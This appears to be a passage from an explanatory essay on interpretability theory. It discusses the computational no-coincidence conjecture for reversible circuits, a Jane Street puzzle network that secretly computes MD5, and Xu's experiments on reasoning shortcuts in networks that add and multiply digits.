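Another theorem shows that if every model in one class has an arbitrarily accurate counterpart in another, about log(1/δ)/ε random inputs are enough to choose a counterpart with error at most ε, with probability 1 − δ. For an error of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 300 inputs, up to a constant factor, however large the two classes are. The theorem bounds only the amount of data needed and doesn't provide an efficient way to find the counterpart.

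### Whether a checkable explanation exists

An explanation that is hard to find may still be easy to check. A few hundred random inputs can test a proposed approximate symmetry, and Wu and colleagues turned their account of group-operation networks into a guarantee of accuracy. But an exact claim may be true without a short proof. If NP and coNP differ, as most experts expect, then for some formulas in the AND construction, flipping b never changes the output but no short proof shows this.

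The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* asks whether something weaker than a proof always exists. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

The formal version concerns reversible logic circuits, in which every gate's output determines its input. Each circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

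For n = 10, there are 2²⁰ inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random permutation, each would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of finding none would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do produce none, but for a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the ten final zeros into ones.

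The center conjectures that there is an efficient verifier that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice about it, with two properties:

- For every circuit that has the coincidence, some advice makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

The 99% is essential because deciding whether a circuit has the coincidence is coNP-hard. The proof resembles the AND construction. For any formula φ, it builds a circuit whose input consists of three n-bit strings x, y and z. The circuit leaves the input unchanged if φ(x) is true and flips every bit of z otherwise. An input ending in n zeros then gives an output ending in n zeros exactly when φ(x) is true, so the circuit has the coincidence exactly when φ has no solution. (The center's footnote has "satisfiable" here, apparently a slip.) A verifier that never accepted a circuit without the coincidence would therefore give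 short proofs for a coNP-hard problem, and NP would equal coNP.

Advice can make the coincidence unsurprising without proving it. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no apparent pattern. Only the 2ⁿ possible values of the middle n bits matter, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving n final zeros, so the chance that none does is about 37%. For n = 10, pointing out that the circuit leaves the first ten bits unchanged raises the estimated chance of the coincidence from 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ to 37%. The verifier may have to accept this as an explanation, even though some such circuits don't have the coincidence.

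The center rejected an earlier version of the conjecture, which concerned circuits that output 1 on every input. A verifier could have tested such a circuit without advice by running it on a few random inputs, much as a few hundred checks are enough to verify an approximate symmetry.

If the conjecture is true, the advice exists, but there may be no efficient way to find it. The conjecture therefore doesn't answer the pessimistic argument about finding explanations. It would count against the further worry that some surprising behaviour has no explanation at all.

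The conjecture is unproven and concerns random circuits, not trained networks. The center is interested in it because it wants to explain why a trained network performs surprisingly well compared with a random one. People don't need to be able to understand these explanations, since the center plans to use them in calculations such as estimating the probability of rare failures. The center also doesn't want to assume, as Boix-Adserà's theorem does, that weighted sums of neurons represent the important features. It says it may look for a different research direction if the conjecture is false. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms.

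### A network with a hash function inside

A puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street shows that a question about a network can stay hard even after someone understands how the network works. The firm published the complete weights of a network that outputs 0 for almost all text inputs, and asked people to work out what the network does. Its blog describes how a university student named Alex solved the puzzle.

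Alex saw that all the weights were whole numbers, which meant someone had built the network by hand. The last two layers compared 16 numbers, each between 0 and 255, with 16 fixed targets. Each comparison used the same combination of three ReLU units that picks out nodes of a given degree in the graph networks. This combination gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The final layer added the 16 results and subtracted 15, so the output was 1 only if all 16 numbers matched.

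He then had to find an input that produced the target numbers. He translated the network into a system of equations and inequalities, but the solver ran without finishing. He merged neurons that only copied values or duplicated one another. This reduced the system from about two million nodes to 75,000, which was still too many. Next, he worked out the range of values each neuron could take, which let him turn the problem into a satisfiability problem with 200,000 variables. After a day, a satisfiability solver had reduced the number of variables to 20,000, but it got no further.

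Alex made progress by asking what kind of function a puzzle designer would choose. He suspected a hash function, which scrambles text of any length into a fixed number of bytes in a way that is hard to reverse. The pattern of layer widths repeated 32 times, which also suggested a standard hash function. He ran several of these on the same text as the network, and MD5's output matched the network's.

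The network gave the wrong hash for text longer than 32 characters. Alex matched its neurons to the variables in MD5 and traced the error to the first seven layers, which stored the length of the text incorrectly. Jane Street told him the error was unintentional. So the network's designers had a slightly wrong explanation of it, and tests on short texts would have confirmed that explanation.

By then Alex could describe the whole computation, including the error, but he still couldn't find the input. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible MD5 hashes, and knowing the algorithm doesn't give a practical way to reverse it. He succeeded only because the designers had chosen two lowercase English words separated by a space and left hints about this. A computer can easily try all 100 million pairs from a list of 10,000 words. That list was too short, but a longer one contained both words.

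"It outputs 0" accurately describes this network on nearly all inputs, as it did for a formula with one solution in 2⁵⁰. Determining whether any input makes the output 1 is a satisfiability problem, and it remained hard even after the algorithm was identified. The solver had far more success simplifying the network than solving that problem. But someone designed this network to be hard to reverse, so the puzzle is weak evidence about how often such difficulties arise in trained networks.

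### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A task's symmetries can also leave a network's internal concepts undetermined. Suppose a model is trained to judge whether two objects have the same colour, using only the labels "same" and "different". If it internally classifies every red object as blue and every blue object as red, all its answers are still right. The labels therefore can't determine which internal concept means red.

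Xu studies this problem in systems where a trained network identifies concepts and a fixed rule turns them into an answer. A reasoning shortcut is an error in the concepts that leaves the answer right. For example, a driving model might mistake a pedestrian for a red light and still give the right answer, which is to stop. The mistake could matter if another part of the system uses the locations of pedestrians.

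In the main experiment, a network processed images of two handwritten digits, and a fixed rule either added or multiplied them. Training used only the sums or products as labels, not the individual digits. Xu trained ten networks on each task, with 6,000 random pairs per network, and tested each on 2,000 new pairs that included every combination of two digits 20 times.

The networks identified both digits correctly about 97% of the time. For addition, every mistake also changed the answer, so there were no shortcuts. The multiplication networks produced 94 shortcuts in 20,000 tests, all with a product of 0. These shortcuts made up about 2.5% of the 3,800 tests with that product.

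Xu had already analysed the symmetries for each possible answer. Each candidate relabels the values of the first and second digits separately, and it is a symmetry if it preserves the set of pairs that give the answer. For a product of 12, the pairs are (2, 6), (3, 4), (4, 3) and (6, 2), and symmetries can turn any of them into any other. For a product of 0, a symmetry can turn (0, 3) into (0, 8), but not into (0, 0), because it must leave 0 unchanged in both positions. Among the 49 sums and products that more than one pair of digits can give, a product of 0 was the only one whose pairs fell into separate orbits.

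The separate orbits and the shortcuts both come from the fact that multiplying by 0 always gives 0, so the orbits don't themselves cause the shortcuts. If a network mistakes a 3 for an 8, the product stays the same when the other digit is 0 and changes otherwise. Training also does little to correct the mistake when the other digit is 0. If the network assigns a 99% probability to that digit being 0, the rule gives at least a 99% probability that the product is 0, however the network classifies the first digit.

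To separate the effects of arithmetic and training, Xu simulated random mistakes at the rates at which each network confused one digit with another. Of the simulated mistakes that preserved the answer, 99.9% also occurred at 0, so the arithmetic alone explains why they occur there. But the trained networks averaged 9.4 such mistakes each, compared with 6.2 in the simulation. Xu's analysis of the training loss suggests that the weak correction accounts for the excess, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

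Xu then changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0. The new rule adds 3 to each digit, multiplies the results, and subtracts 3 from the product, all modulo 10. Since 7 + 3 is 0 modulo 10, combining 7 with any digit now gives 7. Ten newly trained networks produced 33 shortcuts, all where the answer was 7. The shortcuts therefore weren't due to the shape of a handwritten 0.

The ambiguity affected only individual images next to a 0, and these networks had not swapped two digits throughout. No relabelling of the digits preserves every sum or every product, so a network that consistently exchanged 3 and 8 would get many answers wrong. In the colour example, by contrast, the model can swap the concepts everywhere without giving a wrong answer.

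Symmetry analysis also predicted shortcuts where Xu found none. The same network read both digits, so arguably only symmetries that relabel both digits the same way should count. Under that stricter rule, (1, 1) and (0, 2) fall into separate orbits even though both add up to 2, and the same kind of split occurs for twelve answers besides the product 0. Xu found no shortcuts at any of those twelve in 12,000 tests.
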